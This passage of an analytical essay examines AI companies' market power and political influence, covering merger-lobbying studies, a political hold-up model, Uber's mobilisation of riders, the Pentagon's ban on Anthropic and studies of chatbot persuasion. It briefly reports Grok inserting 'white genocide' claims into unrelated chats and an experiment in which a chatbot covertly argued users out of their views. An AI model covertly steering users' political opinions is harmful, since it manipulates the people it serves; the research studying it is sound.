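Defaults probably matter for AI assistants too, though they may not favour the companies that control the phones. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, even though Google and Apple controlled most people's phones. If people stay with the first chatbot they tried because they underestimate the others, OpenAI benefits. Researchers could test this by repeating the search experiment with chatbots, paying ChatGPT users to use Claude or Gemini for two weeks.

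Search data seems to matter less for training AI than for running a search engine. Mehta found that Google had considered using records of searches and clicks in the first stage of training its Gemini models, but decided that the benefits were not worth the cost. But chatbots also need to look things up, and Google's search index helps with that. Witnesses told the court that a newcomer could fairly soon build an index good enough for 80% of queries, but that the remaining 20% were much harder because the answers are on obscure pages. A company with an excellent model may therefore still depend on a competitor for obscure facts, such as the results of last week's local election.

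Buying defaults is also more expensive for an AI company, because a chatbot's answers use a lot of computing power, whereas an extra search costs Google very little. If a default brought in 100 million users who each cost $20 a year to serve, the company would spend $2 billion a year on top of what it paid the phone maker. Advertising or subscriptions could cover that cost, and the loop would then be much more like the one in search.

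Ordinary chatbots have little of the network effect that protects WhatsApp. Agents that shop for people could be more like app stores, because customers would want an agent that works with the most shops. If the company that owns such an agent charged shops the commission that Colville expects, it might also find ways to keep charging after losing in court, as Apple did.

Slow court cases matter most where market leadership changes slowly. The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and by the final judgment OpenAI had become one of Google's main competitors. A five-year case about AI models could easily end after the defendant had lost its lead, as the case against Meta did. In cloud computing, where the same three companies have led for years, the defendant would probably still be dominant when the case ended and would have had five more years of profits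 to invest.

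## Whether market power buys political influence

Competition cases take years, but a government can reshape a market with one decision, for example by setting a standard that only the leading firm can meet. If a dominant firm can obtain such decisions, it can use its profits to gain political influence that protects those profits. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", and the East India Company showed that it can happen. Economists have since tried to work out at what point such a cycle would stop, and to measure the links between profits and political influence across thousands of firms instead of a few notorious ones.

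### A loop that limits itself

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, modelled how market power and political influence affect each other, using two firms and one policymaker. The firms sell the same product, but the leader can make it more cheaply. In each round, the leader decides whether to invest in cutting its cost further. The policymaker, who cares only about her own gain, then decides whether to impose a technical standard that the leader can meet and its rival cannot. The standard gives the leader a monopoly for that round. Without it, the two firms compete, and the rival learns enough from competing to improve its technology by one step.

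In return for protection, the leader pays the policymaker a fixed share of what it gains:

payment = share × (leader's profit as a monopolist − leader's profit with competition)

Suppose the price is p = 10 − Q, where Q is the total number of units sold, and the leader's cost is 2 per unit. As a monopolist, it would sell 4 units at a price of 6 and earn 4 × (6 − 2) = 16. If the rival competes with a cost of c, and each firm sells the quantity that is most profitable given the other's, the leader sells (6 + c)/3 units and earns the square of that number. With a share of one half, the results are:

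| Rival's cost | Price with competition | Leader's profit with competition | Value of protection to the leader | Payment to the policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.00 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5.67 | 13.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |

Protection is worth most to the leader when the rival's cost is only slightly higher than the leader's. A rival whose cost is 6 or more cannot make a profit even at the monopoly price, so the leader has no reason to pay anyone to exclude it.

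The policymaker therefore wants a leader, but not one so far ahead that it no longer needs her. Suppose she values a payment in the next round at 80% of one today, and the rival's cost falls by 0.5 in each round that it competes. When the rival's cost is 5, she can either protect the leader and collect 1.28 in this round and every later one, or let the rival in, collect nothing now, and get 1.88 in every later round because the rival will be stronger. Since 0.8 × 1.88 = 1.50 is more than 1.28, she lets it in. When the rival's cost is 4, letting it in for a round would raise her later payments from 2.44 to 2.99. But 0.8 × 2.99 = 2.39 is slightly less than 2.44, so she keeps protecting the leader.

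A small lead brings a firm protection, which stops its rival from catching up and gives the leader a chance to pull further ahead. This loop reinforces itself until the lead passes a certain point, when the firm loses its protection. Callander and colleagues describe the policymaker as trying to "manage competition".

### Why the limit may not help customers

The leader can anticipate this. Suppose the rival's cost is 4 and the leader could cut its own cost from 2 to 1.5. If it kept its protection, its profit after paying the policymaker would rise from 13.6 to 15.8. But by the same calculation as before, the larger lead would be just enough to make the policymaker let the rival in. The leader would then earn 13.4, less than it earns now, so it doesn't invest even if the improvement costs nothing.

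The market gets stuck there, with a protected monopoly, a high price and no further progress. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that firms invest more under competition than under monopoly, because a better product also wins customers from rivals. In Callander and colleagues' model, an improvement instead brings a rival back, which they call a "reverse Arrow effect". They find that the leader's technology ends up no better, and typically worse, than if the government had permanently guaranteed its monopoly. Without a policymaker, the rival would eventually have caught up.

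The outcome changes if the excluded rival eventually leaves the market for good. The policymaker then has nothing left to sell. The leader keeps the whole 16 and can invest without losing its protection, so its technology improves, but its dominance is now permanent. It made a small early lead permanent by having the government shut out its rival, but anyone who looked at the market only at this stage would see an efficient monopolist with no political help and might conclude that it had won fairly.

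This version may be more relevant to AI models. If a rule stopped an independent lab with large training bills from selling its best model for a year or two, the lab could run out of money, even if the rule was later repealed.

The model unrealistically assumes that the same policymaker stays in office forever, that there are no voters or courts, and that the rival cannot offer her a better deal. It also needs a standard that reliably separates the leader from the rest. First place in frontier AI changes hands within months, so a company that asked for such a standard might fail to meet it the following year. Callander and colleagues give a good reason why the loop could stop, but whether real firms behave this way is an empirical question.

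### What firms do after a merger

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tests whether gaining market power leads firms to spend more on politics. It studies mergers from 1999 to 2017 between large American companies, most of them publicly traded. Mergers are useful for this test because each one removes an independent firm on a known date.

They expected lobbying to rise because competition usually erodes the return on it. Suppose each domestic firm in the market above has a cost of 2 per unit, and the government taxes a foreign substitute, so that customers are willing to pay 1 more for each unit of the domestic product. The price becomes p = 11 − Q. If ten firms compete, their combined profit rises by only 1.4, or 0.14 each. Two firms would gain 3.8 together, and a monopolist would gain 4.25. A merger can therefore make a favourable rule more valuable to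 the firms involved, even if the new company is no bigger than the two old ones combined.

But mergers could also reduce lobbying. If a market leader lobbies for a rule and a challenger lobbies against it, the merged company can stop paying for both campaigns.

To avoid being misled by the arithmetic of adding two budgets together, the researchers treated companies that would later merge as one unit from the start. If two firms merged in 2010, their lobbying in 2005 was already counted together. The researchers then adjusted for the unit's total revenue and estimated the effect of mergers in two ways:

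- **A panel event study** compared each unit's spending before and after a merger with that of firms that were not merging. It allowed for trends in each industry and for firms that lobby more in election years. Its weakness is that something else, such as a new law, might prompt a firm both to merge and to lobby.
- **A differential exposure design** used the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earns most of its revenue in an industry where many firms are merging is more likely to merge too, whatever its own political plans. The researchers predicted each unit's mergers from these waves and from its original mix of industries, and used only the predicted part to estimate the effect on lobbying.

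The average merger was followed by a lasting rise in lobbying spending of $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15% to 35% of what merging firms typically spent. The estimated rise was about $140,000 a year in the event study and $300,000 in the exposure design. It was larger for big firms and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. Trade associations also spent more when firms in their industry merged. Campaign donations seemed to rise too, but by much less and not in every version of the analysis.

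Mergers led some firms to start lobbying for the first time. In the event study, a merger raised the chance that a firm would set up its own lobbying team by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when few firms lobbied at all. The exposure design gave an estimate of about 7 points. Firms that had set up a team went on to lobby in 87% of the remaining half-years, so a single merger can lead to lobbying that continues long after the original reason for it has gone.

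Cowgill and colleagues also tested two innocent explanations. If firms lobbied mainly to get their mergers approved, their lobbying spending should have risen before the mergers, but it barely did. If merged firms were defending themselves against hostile politicians, their managers should have talked more about political risk on calls with investors, but they did not.

There is still some doubt about whether mergers cause the extra lobbying, because a change in regulation can set off a wave of mergers and also give firms a separate reason to lobby. The event study reduces this doubt, since it gave similar results when the researchers compared firms in the same industry at the same time. The extra $300,000 a year is modest, about 2% of what Google spent on lobbying in 2014, although the average includes many firms that never lobby. The results also may not apply directly to AI, where large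 companies have often bought minority stakes in labs instead of merging with them.

### The dispute over lobbying data

*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023), a study of whole industries, points the other way. It uses nearly a million US federal lobbying reports, also from 1999 to 2017, to test the case for "political antitrust", the idea that competition law should limit firms' political power as well as their economic power. If that case is right, a few firms should dominate lobbying in industries where a few firms dominate sales.

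McCarty and Shahshahani found no such pattern. If anything, lobbying was less concentrated in the more concentrated sectors, and those sectors did not spend a significantly larger share of their revenue on it. When a firm grew, its lobbying grew more slowly than its revenue, whether or not it was among the top firms in its sector. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms that spent the most on lobbying were also among the 100 with the highest revenue.

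Technology companies varied a lot in how much they spent on lobbying. Google spent nothing on federal lobbying until 2003, but by 2011 it was spending more than Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Facebook or Twitter. Apple often had the highest revenue of the six after 2010, yet from 2012 only Twitter spent less on lobbying. A rich company can evidently become a major lobbying force within a decade, but not every rich company does.

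These findings conflict less with the merger study than they seem to. Suppose two equal firms each spend $1 million on lobbying, and a firm with twice the revenue typically spends $1.4 million. If only size mattered, merging would cut their combined spending from $2 million to $1.4 million. Cowgill and colleagues find that merging firms spend more, so losing a competitor seems to affect lobbying differently from growth alone. If the merged firm, its remaining rivals and their trade association all lobby more, total spending can rise without becoming more concentrated.

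It is harder to explain why concentrated sectors don't spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, but the industry data are rough. McCarty and Shahshahani left out eight of the 20 sectors, including manufacturing and retail, because the figures were missing. Their measure of economic concentration was updated only every five years. The sectors are also so broad that a firm could dominate its own market without much effect on its sector's measured concentration. The merger study is better evidence about what a firm does when it gains market power, because it follows the same firms through the change. The industry study is still a good reason to doubt that a handful of giants have taken over lobbying as a whole.

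In The Sling's *The Abundance Movement's Blindside*, the lawyer Randy Kim objects that lobbying reports miss the channels of influence that matter most today. In 2010 the US Supreme Court allowed groups formally independent of candidates to spend unlimited amounts on politics. Much of that money now passes through "super PACs", which can also raise unlimited amounts, and through non-profits that don't have to name their donors. Other influence comes from owning newspapers or social networks and from funding research. Kim also says that many lobbyists began calling themselves "strategic consultants" after a 2007 law tightened disclosure, so their work disappeared from the records.

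In Kim's figures, reported lobbying levelled off after 2010 while independent political spending rose sharply. He thinks the money moved from lobbying to independent spending. McCarty and Shahshahani concede that other channels exist, but cite research suggesting that firms tend to use them together. If so, lobbying would still be a reasonable guide to the overall pattern. In the merger study, campaign donations seemed to rise along with lobbying, which slightly supports their view.

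Kim's objection is hardest to answer when it concerns personal spending by a company's owners, which neither source of data covers. Kim calculates that Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 American election, over ten times what Google spent on federal lobbying in any year of McCarty and Shahshahani's data. But such spending depends on personal wealth, only some of which comes from market power. Someone who owned shares in many competitive businesses could be just as rich, so stricter competition law would not necessarily reduce this kind of influence.

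### From influence back to market power

More lobbying strengthens a firm's market position only if it works. McCarty and Shahshahani note that many studies have found that lobbying wins policy benefits for those who pay for it. Cowgill and colleagues cite other studies in which politically connected firms were more likely to receive government aid and to avoid enforcement. But a policy benefit, such as a tax break, can make a firm richer without keeping competitors out of its market.

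Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman (2025) tested this part of the loop more directly in *Political Activism and Market Power*. They found that politically active firms gained market power when government policy was unusually uncertain, and that the gain was long-lasting and larger for big firms. Industries with many politically active firms also had fewer new and growing businesses and less competition from imports.

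Politically active firms may gain by investing heavily while others hold back. Suppose the government is deciding whether to subsidise a new kind of battery. A company whose lobbyists talk to the relevant committee every week may have a good idea of the outcome and start building its factory, while a rival waits for the vote and opens a year later. The company benefits from knowing sooner than its rivals what the law will be, even if it does nothing to change the law. That advantage would be valuable in AI, where the rules are still unsettled.

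The result is more convincing than a simple comparison between firms that lobby and firms that don't, because it concerns uncertain periods, when political knowledge should matter most. But politically active firms may also have more cash or better managers, which would help them through uncertain times anyway. Ferracuti and colleagues call political activity only "a likely contributing factor" in the dominance of large firms.

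This makes the link from political influence back to lasting market power the worst supported in the loop. The merger study makes the link from market power to political spending the best supported. Cowgill and colleagues describe a full feedback loop in a summary of their work for a general audience, but their data end with the spending. None of these studies estimates how much the whole loop amplifies market power. To do so, researchers would have to trace particular rules, recording which firms lobbied for them, what the final text said and whether fewer newcomers entered the market afterwards.

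### Market power and democracy

Political influence could also do harm without strengthening anyone's market position. *(Market) power is (political) power! The pressure of declining competition on democracy* (Basihos, 2025) compared market power with the quality of democracy in 80 countries from 1990 to 2019. It measured market power as the average markup of price over cost, using the accounts of more than 57,000 listed companies. The democracy scores came from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that tracks elections and political freedoms worldwide.

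Market power could weaken democracy, but powerful firms may also flourish where democracy is already weak. To separate cause from effect, Basihos used unexpected events at individual companies. In many countries, a few firms are so large that a hit product or a broken supply chain at one of them changes the national average markup. Such events should have nothing to do with politics, so if democracy scores fall after events that raise markups, market power is probably part of the cause.

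Basihos found that rising market power accounted for about a quarter of the recent worldwide decline in democracy and, according to Basihos's later summary, nearly 42% of the decline in the United States since 1995. Almost all of the effect came from the largest 5% of firms. A rise in markups across firms of every size had no detectable effect. Where markups rose, elections became less clean, corruption increased and the media became more biased.

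Basihos found no significant effect of market power on the rule of law or on the state's ability to run services and manage its finances. Income inequality did not explain the link that the study did find. Basihos concludes that powerful firms may want to manipulate the state for their own benefit without breaking it. If so, some of the institutions that could restrain them may survive. That would matter for Zingales's theory, in which independent courts help determine how far firms can use wealth to gain political power and use that power to gain more wealth.

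The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The method works only if surprises at big companies affect politics solely through market power. But a good year for the main oil company in a small country also brings in tax revenue, which the government could use to buy support before an election. The American figure is especially uncertain because it rests on a relationship estimated across 80 very different countries. Katic and Mizruchi's *Enemy of the (democratic) state* reaches a broadly similar conclusion from data on 120 countries, so the general finding doesn't depend on one dataset.

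### When politicians capture firms

All of this research treats companies as the ones seeking influence. Ducci and Miller, in *Competition and Political Power*, argue that the greater danger may be politicians capturing large firms, which is easier than people usually recognise. They warn that using antitrust law to limit corporate power could make this worse. For example, it might let officials pressure a company by threatening to bring a competition case or offering to drop one.

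The political scientist Erik Peinert thinks both dangers are real but arise under different political conditions. In an ordinary democracy, a company with many lines of business can approach many politicians and agencies and play them off against one another. But if a leader is willing to punish opponents, each of those contacts gives the government a way to pressure the company. After a call from President Trump, for instance, Amazon dropped a plan to show customers how much tariffs added to prices. Peinert suggests that Amazon knew how many other ways the government could hurt it.

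His historical example is Germany in 1933, where a few large firms had come to dominate industry during the 1920s. At a meeting with Hitler at Hermann Göring's official residence, leading industrialists were asked to fund the Nazi election campaign. They paid, and kept paying for years while the regime tightened its control over their businesses.

Peinert would prevent this by banning conglomerates, especially in the media and online information, even where they don't harm competition. A leader would then have to threaten thousands of separate owners instead of a few dozen. His evidence is a set of recent examples, and the companies may have had other reasons for giving way. But the argument fits AI well, because the largest companies now work in several layers of the supply chain, so a government has more parts of their business to threaten.

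Political weakness wouldn't necessarily make these firms less dominant. Peinert notes that a political leader can reward loyal companies by approving harmful mergers. In Callander and colleagues' terms, capture by politicians means that the policymaker takes a larger share of the value of protection. When the rival's cost is 3, protection is worth 7 to the leading firm. If the policymaker takes nine tenths of that instead of half, the firm keeps 0.7, but the rival is still shut out and customers still pay 6 instead of 5.

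## How firms make themselves costly to regulate without lobbying

A company can sometimes escape regulation without lobbying by designing its product so that a new rule would hurt its own customers, who then vote against the rule. Gratton and Lee (2026) call this political hold-up in *Market Power Is Power*. It resembles the problem of the custom-built machine in Zingales's theory, with voters in the place of the factory. Voters can change the law at any time, but once a company has built its technology, they have to consider how a change would affect the prices they pay.

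### A product that voters won't regulate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to deliver groceries by drone in a town where most residents would order once a week and have no good alternative. Night flights keep everyone awake, and each resident would pay $2 a week to end the noise. The company can build one of two systems. System A has small depots around the town and could switch to daytime flights fairly cheaply. System B has one distant depot and depends on flying all night. The company passes any cost increase on to customers in full.

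| System | Cost per delivery | Harm from noise | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, night flights allowed | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| A, night flights banned | $5.00 | – | $5.00 |
| B, night flights allowed | $4.50 | $2.00 | $6.50 |
| B, night flights banned | $9.00 | – | $9.00 |

If the company builds A, a ban on night flights adds $1 to each delivery and spares each resident $2 worth of noise, so the town votes for the ban. If it builds B, the ban adds $4.50 to each delivery, so the town votes against it. The company sells more at a lower price, so it builds B, which it can run at $4.50 without a ban, instead of A, which it would have to run at $5 with one.

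Each customer bears a cost of $6.50 a week, compared with $5 under A with a ban. Even A without a ban would have been better for everyone, including the company, because it is the cheapest system to run. But the residents can't credibly promise not to impose a ban, since they would gain from one as soon as the company had built A. Passing the ban in advance doesn't help either, because the company can still build B and wait for the majority to repeal the ban.

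### Why it takes market power

The plan fails if customers can easily switch to a competitor. Suppose a van service is just as good and currently costs $1 more than the drones. If a ban raised the drones' price by $4.50, residents would switch to the vans and lose only $1. That is less than they would pay to be rid of the noise, so they would vote for the ban. The company needs many customers who would stay even if its price rose by $2. If only 40% of residents used the drones, the other 60% could get rid of the noise without paying more and would outvote the drone users.

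A competitor could also spoil the plan by building A. The town could then ban night flights and buy from the competitor at $5, while the company with B would have costs of $9 and lose its customers.

Gratton and Lee show that when customers' sensitivity to price is roughly constant, two familiar statistics capture most of this power: the firm's market share and its Lerner index. Market share indicates how many voters a rule would hurt. The Lerner index (L) matters partly because a firm with a high one has profit to spare for a technology that isn't the cheapest. Such a firm also passes on more of any increase in its costs, because in this version of the model

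price = marginal cost / (1 − L)

An extra $1 of cost raises the price by $1.25 when the index is 0.2 and by $2 when it is 0.5, so regulation hurts customers more when the index is higher. The index probably overstates AI labs' market power, because much of their margin has to pay for training.

### Why campaign-finance reform misses it, and what might work

Even if a country banned lobbying and political donations, the town would still vote against the ban on night flights, because with B in place the ban really would make most people worse off. Gratton and Lee think this may help explain why companies spend so little on politics. They expect firms with market power to spend less on buying favours and more on telling voters and officials what harm a rule would do. Their theory is therefore compatible with both high and low lobbying budgets, which makes it hard to test with the data that Cowgill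 and colleagues or McCarty and Shahshahani used.

Some other obvious remedies fail for the same reason. If the town leaves the decision to independent experts, the majority can later take back that power. If the town lets the company regulate itself, hoping to get A, the majority will want to withdraw that permission once A exists. A noise tax, with the revenue shared among the residents, works somewhat better. But the company may still be able to choose a system for which stopping night flights and raising prices would cost less than the tax.

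Voters therefore need a rule they can't easily repeal. Suppose the company could profitably turn at most 60% of voters against a ban, and 75% would prefer A with a ban to what they would get without one. If passing or repealing a law takes a two-thirds majority, the 75% can pass the ban and the 60% can't repeal it, so the company builds A. If only 65% supported the ban initially, it would not pass.

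Such a rule could be a constitutional amendment or an international treaty. Voters could also set up an independent authority that covers many industries and give its mandate the same protection. Gratton and Lee also want competition authorities to watch industry standards, because several firms that are each too small to hold up voters could all agree to build B.

A rule that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, which is a serious drawback in AI, where a sensible rule may be obsolete within two years. The same procedure can also protect companies. If repealing a law against regulating the drones took a two-thirds majority, the law would survive as long as more than a third of voters wanted to keep it. Gratton and Lee point out that such a law might even leave customers better off, since the company would have less reason to build B. If voters have no way to bind themselves, they may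 turn to a populist leader who promises to regulate regardless of the consequences, or demand that the state take over the company.

### How Uber used its riders

Gratton and Lee offer a theory rather than a statistical test. Their most vivid example is the ride-hailing company Uber. Mark MacGann, who led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, later leaked 124,000 company records to journalists. *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament*, from the investigative network ICIJ, reports that he testified, "We weaponized our drivers and we weaponized our customers." Uber responded that it makes no excuses for its past and has changed under the chief executive who took over in 2017.

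Uber would launch in a city, sometimes breaking local law, and quickly sign up as many riders as it could. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes how, if the city then proposed an unwelcome rule, Uber often added a tab to its app that let riders object with one click. Riders had no organisation of their own, so Uber could decide when they protested and what their message said. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) calls this "surrogate representation".

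Culpepper and Thelen call the resulting influence "platform power". They think it often works before anyone protests, because politicians don't want to be blamed for taking away something their voters use every day. Comparing Uber with Airbnb supports this. Uber's riders mostly vote in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests mostly vote somewhere else, and many cities have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Union, where far more of its customers live. The comparison isn't perfect, because Airbnb also angered tenants who blamed it for taking homes off the market.

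Uber's power over cities had limits. In 2015 it defeated a proposal to cap the number of its cars in New York, partly by showing riders in its app how long they might have to wait, but the city imposed a cap three years later. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, concludes from the New York case that whether regulation succeeds depends on who can assemble a broad coalition. Uber also lost in Denmark, where the largest union made comic videos about how drivers' tax evasion hurt the welfare state. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Uber lost there because Danes had started to think about it as citizens instead of as customers. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, finds that in New York, Madrid and Berlin the company often adapted to local rules while continuing to challenge them.

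Officials who don't depend on voters may also be harder for firms to pressure. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service in India and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be the biggest threat to platform power for this reason. Gratton and Lee would add that voters must not be able to overrule them easily.

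The Uber case is good evidence that a company can use its customers against regulators, but it doesn't show that Uber chose a worse technology to do so. Uber also lobbied heavily, so some of its victories may have had little to do with riders. Apple's closed iPhone might be a better example of the choice between A and B. Apple warned that rules letting other app stores onto the phone would make it less secure. Gratton and Lee say it is difficult to know whether this is true, but a company in Apple's position could gain from a design that made it true.

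### When the government is the customer

A government that relies on a company's AI may hesitate to act against it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks. But in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts.

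Replacing Claude took much longer than banning it. In September, Pentagon officials expected to finish moving their classified work off Anthropic within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, it was still unclear whether the military had an adequate replacement, and it had reportedly struggled to remove Claude from critical systems (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

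But this dependence did not protect Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI took on more of the work. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were suddenly calling small defence start-ups. Like the van service in the drone town, these competitors made it bearable to punish one supplier, although switching was slow and probably expensive.

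The government was also punishing a company for restricting its own technology, whereas the usual worry is that a company will escape government restrictions. So the episode fits Peinert's warning about governments pressuring firms better than it fits political hold-up. A safety rule that applied to every AI lab would be a harder test, because the Pentagon couldn't avoid the disruption by changing suppliers.

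Civilian agencies also still have some bargaining power. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has been drafting its own terms for AI contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the revised terms, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. If these agencies depended completely on their suppliers, we would expect them to accept the suppliers' terms.

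### Researchers who need the companies' help

Voters can judge what a rule would cost them only if someone independent can work it out. In Gratton and Lee's main model, everyone knows what A and B would cost with and without regulation. Gratton and Lee expect people to know much less about a new technology such as AI. A company may then not need to build B. If it builds A, voters may still leave it alone because they wrongly fear that regulation would be ruinous.

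AI companies have some control over what outsiders can find out. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust part of METR's conclusion about the pace of Anthropic's research without being able to check it. Only Anthropic has the records showing how often Americans discuss elections with Claude, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of 250,000 conversations.

Money could also influence research. MacGann told the European Parliament that Uber had paid academics to produce favourable findings from skewed data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs OpenResearch, a non-profit that studies whether a guaranteed income could help people who lose their jobs to AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. But OpenResearch's experiment, which economists published in November 2026, found that people who received the money worked somewhat less, a result a sponsor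 would be unlikely to want.

Researchers can still learn a lot without the companies' cooperation, because anyone can rent a commercial model and test it. But they usually can't retrain a closed model or see what its developer tried and abandoned, and they often need to do so to estimate the cost of a rule. These examples show that AI companies can withhold information, but not that the companies have changed anyone's conclusions. There is much less evidence of such influence than there is about Uber's use of its riders.

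Publishing more might not solve the problem either, because if voters learned that A was cheap to regulate, the company might build B instead. Gratton and Lee call transparency a "double-edged sword" because it could lead to either better rules or worse technology.

### Whether an assistant can change its users' minds

People who rely on an AI assistant for information might oppose a rule that would take it away. The assistant's owner might also use it to influence them, which would be a separate source of power because political hold-up doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

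Chatbots can persuade people who agree to a debate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people seldom ask their assistant to argue with them about politics, and they may notice if it does so unprompted. In May 2025, xAI's Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users quickly noticed.

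Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own chatbot, with web search and other features of commercial assistants, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

- For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
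- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group also used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point change could easily have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A more precise measure, based on three questions, showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

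The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen. Even then, basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter the arguments changed their views less than a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark is probably less convincing than a sustained argument.

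Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would risk losing customers to a competitor.

The 21 points probably overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation, because the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 40% of the effect had disappeared after three weeks. The covert result might understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model specifically to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. But the result might also overstate a company's influence on other topics, because few people have firm views on the topic they chose and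 it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections.

An AI company that wanted to defeat a bill would therefore probably do better to appeal to its users openly, as Uber did. Most users would have no reason to sit through a long argument unpaid, and the bill's supporters could reply. The company might still win a close vote, where even one percentage point can matter.

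### Where AI doesn't fit the model

Many AI users can switch providers, unlike the drone company's customers. If a rule ruined one assistant, most people could open another within a minute, and most companies already use more than one family of models. Switching is harder for an organisation that has built a model into critical systems, as the Pentagon found, or for someone whose personal agent has adapted to their habits over a year. Political hold-up is therefore more plausible for embedded models and personal agents than for an ordinary chatbot.

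Gratton and Lee also assume that a company can't undo its choice of technology, but AI labs replace their models every few months. Suppose the drone company could rebuild B as A within 26 weeks of a ban. During those weeks, customers would bear $9 a week instead of $6.50, an extra $65. After that they would bear $5 instead of $6.50, so they would recover the $65 in about 43 weeks. A town that looked two years ahead would vote for the ban even though the company had built B. Data centres last much longer than models, so a company could make a more credible threat by building one in a way that made regulation expensive.

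Competition between labs makes hold-up harder still, because any lab could gain customers by building a model that could comply with new rules at low cost. But if that lab had too few chips to serve the other labs' customers, voters would still lose if a new rule passed. The labs could also agree on a technical standard that made the rule expensive for all of them to follow, as in Gratton and Lee's warning about industry standards.

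Gratton and Lee don't identify an AI company that has deliberately built something like system B. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because a product that is costly to regulate may simply be the best one its developer could make. The clearest proof would be internal documents showing that a lab had rejected a cheaper design because it would have been easier to regulate.

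## AI companies and the rules that govern them

On 11 June 2026 Anthropic released a draft law on testing frontier models, along with an essay in which Amodei set out what governments should do about AI and promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's policy work. The next day the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no specifics and that it had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

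A company that controlled its regulators would be unlikely to get such a letter. But we can't tell from Anthropic's setbacks in one week whether the industry as a whole bends the rules in its favour, and AI companies have also had many successes.

### How capture would differ from advocacy

Every industry argues about its own rules, and AI companies know things about their models that officials need to hear. A count of their victories therefore can't show that they have captured anyone. If an industry gets its way on eight bills out of ten, lawmakers may have agreed with it all along, or the two bills it lost may have mattered more than the other eight. Other patterns are more informative:

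| What to look at | Ordinary advocacy | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure decisions | Firms do about equally well on both | Firms lose in public and win in the details |
| A rule that large firms support | They bear a fair share of its cost | Smaller rivals bear most of it |
| New evidence of harm | Officials tighten the rule | The rule stays as it was |
| A favour whose reason has gone | It ends | It continues |

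Suppose AI companies won 12 of 20 famous votes and 120 of 200 technical decisions, such as how to define a "frontier model". Their success rate would be 60% on both, so public attention would seem to make no difference. If they instead won 8 of the famous votes and 180 of the technical decisions, their success rate would rise from 40% when voters were watching to 90% when they weren't. That would be much more suspicious, although companies might also do well on technical questions because they understand them better.

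### Deals outside merger review

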